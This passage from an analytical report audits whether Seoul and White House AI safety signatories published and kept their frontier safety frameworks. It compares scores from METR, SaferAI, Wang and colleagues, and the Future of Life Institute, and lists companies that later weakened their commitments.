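IBM's largest current Granite model has 30 billion parameters. Even if all of them are active, the model would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, more than three times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. IBM sells models that businesses can run cheaply on their own computers, so it has little reason to train a much larger one.

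The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi was closer to the frontier before it signed. In 2023 it trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the EU's threshold. Its recent Falcon-H1R has only 7 billion parameters. Naver's listed model has 32 billion, though the company may use larger ones in its own services. Cohere offers a large general-purpose model, but it scores the same as IBM's small model, and Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has never included a Cohere model.

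Samsung Electronics and G42 have no models on the leaderboard. Samsung has developed models for its own devices and staff, and outsiders can't easily test them. G42 is known more for data centres and partnerships than for leading models under its own name.

In both South Korea and the Emirates, the companies that signed no longer have the highest scores. SK Telecom and LG AI Research now have models on the index, with 9 and 8 points. Upstage, another Korean developer, has 14. The best Emirati model, K2 Horizon, scored 18 and comes from the Institute of Foundation Models, part of a university in Abu Dhabi. None of these four developers is on the Seoul list.

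## Audits of what signatories published and did

A company can stop honouring a pledge and still be listed as a signatory. When researchers last checked all twenty Seoul signatories, six had not published the safety framework they had promised, and all six were still listed in June 2026. Other signatories, including all four with frontier models, published a framework and later weakened it.

### Which Seoul signatories published a framework

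The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. A month later, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies that had done so, although xAI's framework was still a draft. METR mentioned in a footnote that IBM and Samsung Electronics had published "similar documents" in response to the Seoul commitments, but did not explain why it left them out of the twelve.

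Samsung's status is therefore uncertain. It named its document an "AI Safety Framework", so it presumably thinks it has kept the promise.

The other six companies are 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, reports that these six had not published frameworks despite their commitments. The paper does not score the IBM and Samsung documents, but it does not list either company among those that had not published frameworks.

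This table combines the framework count with the evidence from model releases:

| Training status in November 2026 | Published a framework | Published a similar document | Nothing published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | | |
| Behind the frontier, or probably so | Amazon, Cohere, Nvidia, xAI | | MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai |
| Not training at that scale, or probably not | Naver | IBM | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Technology Innovation Institute |
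| Unknown | G42, Magic, Microsoft | Samsung Electronics | |

The lack of a framework matters most at MiniMax, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai, because those companies still train large models. A framework from Inflection AI or 01.AI would currently have little to apply to.

The count does not seem to have changed since. METR listed the same twelve companies in the December 2025 version of its report. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), with evidence up to 3 June, found that Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai still had no published framework. There appears to be no later count of all twenty companies, so one of the other four could have published a framework in 2026 without an auditor recording it.

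Mistral may have an unpublished framework. It signed the EU code of practice, whose safety chapter requires companies with systemic-risk models to give the AI Office a framework. An unpublished one could satisfy the AI Office, but Mistral promised in Seoul to publish its framework.

### What the published frameworks contain

A published framework can still omit what the company agreed to put in it. Three of the elements that METR looked for in the twelve frameworks correspond roughly to the Seoul promises about thresholds and stopping:

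| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

Only six companies had all three elements in December 2025: Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company could set a limit on risk without using capability thresholds, so a gap in the table doesn't necessarily mean it broke its promise. But Cohere's framework lacks all three elements and concentrates on problems such as malware and discriminatory outputs. Cohere argued that research on AI systems acting autonomously was not yet mature enough to show they would cause real harm.

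Stelling and colleagues examined the same twelve frameworks in much more detail. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something.

Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The researchers described their standard as aspirational and said low scores might be natural in such a young field. They also calculated that a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The field's youth therefore can't fully explain the low scores, because each of those better practices had already been written down by at least one company.

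G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, so that result warrants some caution. High scores for companies behind the frontier are also harder to interpret in general. The researchers point out that these companies may face less pressure to keep their promises, which makes it easier to publish ambitious ones. G42, for example, promised annual external audits but has no model on the main public leaderboard.

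The Midas Project, the watchdog that noticed Anthropic's deleted web entry, ran its own tracker of the Seoul commitments. It concluded that companies had not met their promises, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. However, the group credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious dangers such as the misuse of AI for biological weapons.

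### Frameworks that companies weakened

No signatory appears to have withdrawn its framework altogether, but at least five have made theirs weaker:

| Company | What changed | Public reason |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards | No clear reason |
| Google DeepMind | Allowed itself to justify a release by comparing its risks with competitors' | No clear reason |
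| Anthropic | Removed its promise to pause even if competitors did not | Published a long explanation |
| OpenAI | Left room to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently | None given in the audits |
| Meta | Weakened its commitment to pause | None given in the audits |

xAI and Google DeepMind changed their frameworks in 2025, while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, so the researchers could compare the versions line by line. In its February draft, xAI said it would notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but in the August version it said only that it "may" do so. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had been AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. The new version refers to "historical rates" and gives no number, which makes it harder for an outsider to argue that a model has crossed the threshold.

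xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. A month later xAI published the final framework without them. The timing looks particularly bad, but it doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because its model had crossed them, and a draft is not a firm commitment. METR still counts xAI among the companies with thresholds, because the final version describes other numerical limits that the company "may utilize".

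Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues mention the revision alongside an argument that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. They treat Anthropic's published explanation as evidence that a company can change its framework openly. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". This criticism of what Anthropic gave up is compatible with Stelling and colleagues' view of how it made the change.

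Anthropic publicly explained its change, as the Seoul commitments require, while xAI and Google DeepMind apparently did not. It is less clear whether a pause that depends on what competitors do satisfies the promise to stop when a model's risks are too high, because the Seoul text includes no such exception.

A company could reply that because it sets its own thresholds, it may measure only the risk its model adds. If a competitor already sells a model that helps amateurs with a dangerous laboratory task, a second model with the same ability adds little risk by this measure, and its developer can release it without crossing its own threshold. The Frontier Model Forum has defended some flexibility of this kind, arguing that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

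Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put a durable alternative in place. The four frontier developers remain signatories to the Seoul pledge and still publish frameworks, but they have weakened the promise that would be hardest for them to keep, which is the closest they have come to leaving.

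### How well companies kept the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen White House signatories. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The promise to red-team models, for example, became three indicators: whether the company tested its models internally, whether it used outside testers, and whether the tests covered all the listed dangers.

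Two of the researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, for a total of 480 decisions. They agreed on about three quarters of them, and the whole team discussed the rest. The team accepted only evidence that companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports.

| Round | Companies | Average score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% | Inflection AI 37%, OpenAI 83% |
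| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% | Adobe and Stability AI 37%, IBM 53% |
| July 2024 | 1 | 13.3% | Apple 13% |
| All rounds | 16 | 53.3% | Apple 13%, OpenAI 83% |

Apple had been a signatory for only five months at the cut-off date, so its score can't be fairly compared with the others. The gap between the 2023 rounds is harder to explain by timing, since both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something. The researchers suspected that the commitments suited the first group's business better.

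Inflection AI's result supports that explanation. The six highest-scoring companies, which averaged 74%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and all had signed in the July round. Inflection signed on the same day but scored 37%, no better than Adobe. This is only one company, but signing early evidently did not guarantee a high score, and being a large, active developer may have mattered more.

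Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another because Palantir has a zero in the text and full marks in the tables. With either score, this area has the lowest average and the overall average rounds to 53%.

The highest average, 92%, was for watermarking, but it is misleading because companies without audio or image models automatically received full marks.

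### How to read a dormant signatory's score

Inflection AI received 11 of the 30 points. It would be easy to conclude that it had broken the other 19 promises, but many of those promises applied only to models that met the scope condition:

| Type of promise | Indicators | Inflection's points |
|---|---|---|
| Only for models in scope | 19 | 8 |
| Regardless of what the company builds | 11 | 3 |

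Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024. They do not appear to have checked whether the scope clause covered that model. Inflection had signed the July 2023 version, which exempts models no stronger than GPT-4. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5, its leading model of 2024, fell just short of GPT-4, so the company had not promised to red-team it or publish a report on it.

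The 11 points Inflection missed on these 19 indicators should therefore count as "not applicable" rather than "broken". The 8 points it received on them should also be set aside, since 4 were for watermarking and probably came automatically. Inflection then scores 3 out of 11, or 27%, on the promises that still applied.

This is lower than the original 37%. Inflection's dormancy explains the absence of red-teaming, but not why the company showed so little evidence of sharing information about risks or supporting safety research. It did earn points for its work on protecting children and for joining a government-run AI safety consortium. Only Inflection and Google got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams.

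Whether the missing red-teaming counts against the company depends on which scope clause applies. It would count under the September 2023 version, which would have covered Inflection-2.5 as the company's best model to date.

On the most natural reading of the Seoul commitments, Inflection owed a framework even without a new model, so it missed a commitment by not producing one. Its lack of test results for new frontier models does not count as a missed commitment, because it apparently had no such models to test.

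### The AI Safety Index of 2026

Future of Life Institute publishes the most recent of these audits. It gave evidence on 37 indicators to seven independent experts, who graded nine companies on everything from safety frameworks to the treatment of whistleblowers. The scores use the American grade scale, on which an A is 4.0 and an F is 0:

| Company | Score | On the Seoul list? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes |
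| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes, as Google |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes |
| Zhipu.ai | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral AI | 0.33 | Yes |

Signing the Seoul commitments is a poor guide to how a company will score. The four best scorers had all signed, but so had the worst. Alibaba Cloud, which never signed, scored higher than xAI and Mistral AI, which did. It scored almost the same as Zhipu.ai, even though reviewers gave Zhipu some credit for having signed.

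The index covers only companies that still invest in frontier models, so it doesn't assess dormant signatories. It omits thirteen of the twenty Seoul signatories, including Inflection AI, 01.AI, Microsoft and Amazon. If a company stopped frontier training, the institute would eventually drop it, and the average score of the remaining signatories could rise without any of them becoming safer.

Some of the evidence also comes from the companies. For example, the index describes Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented" based on the company's own survey answers. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and xAI did not answer in 2026. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so a sceptic might question its choice of indicators, although the outside experts decided the grades.

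The audits sometimes rank companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% against 20%, while the index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling's team scored only what the frameworks commit companies to do, and Meta's framework was more explicit about how disasters might happen. The index also counts research and testing, where Google DeepMind does better than Meta.

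### Do low scores show bad conduct or silence?

The main objection to these audits is that they give low scores to companies that publish little, whatever those companies do in private. A company could guard its model weights extremely well and score zero because it had described none of its precautions. It might have a good reason not to describe them, since the details could help a thief.

Wang and colleagues accept that a company could keep seven of the eight White House commitments without publishing any evidence, because only one is a promise to report publicly. They argue that it is still fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because they made these promises in public and have said they support transparency. They add that each indicator on model weights was met by at least one company, so others could probably disclose more without harming their security.

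This reply is a reasonable argument for more disclosure, but it doesn't show that a company with a low score behaved badly. The problem is worst for the protection of model weights, the area with the lowest scores. The Future of Life Institute chose not to assess spending on it because companies so rarely disclose the figure.

The objection is much weaker for the Seoul frameworks. Signatories promised to publish them, so a company that published nothing did not keep that promise, however careful it may be in private.

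Stelling and colleagues make a similar argument about the contents of frameworks. They chose practices they think companies should document publicly, because a framework is supposed to let outsiders hold a company to account. They also point out that public documents can make a company look better than it is. For example, xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

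Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Zhipu.ai a failing grade but warned that publishing one's own safety rules is much less common in Chinese corporate culture. China also had binding rules on advanced AI, so its companies had less need to regulate themselves. The institute now gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation with the evidence. That makes the grades fairer, but it does not excuse Zhipu for having no safety framework, since the company chose to sign a pledge that required one.

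When a company publishes little, readers can't tell from its documents whether it is careful or careless. An auditor would need access to internal records and staff to find out, and the outside auditors that the 2026 Accord requires may get that access.
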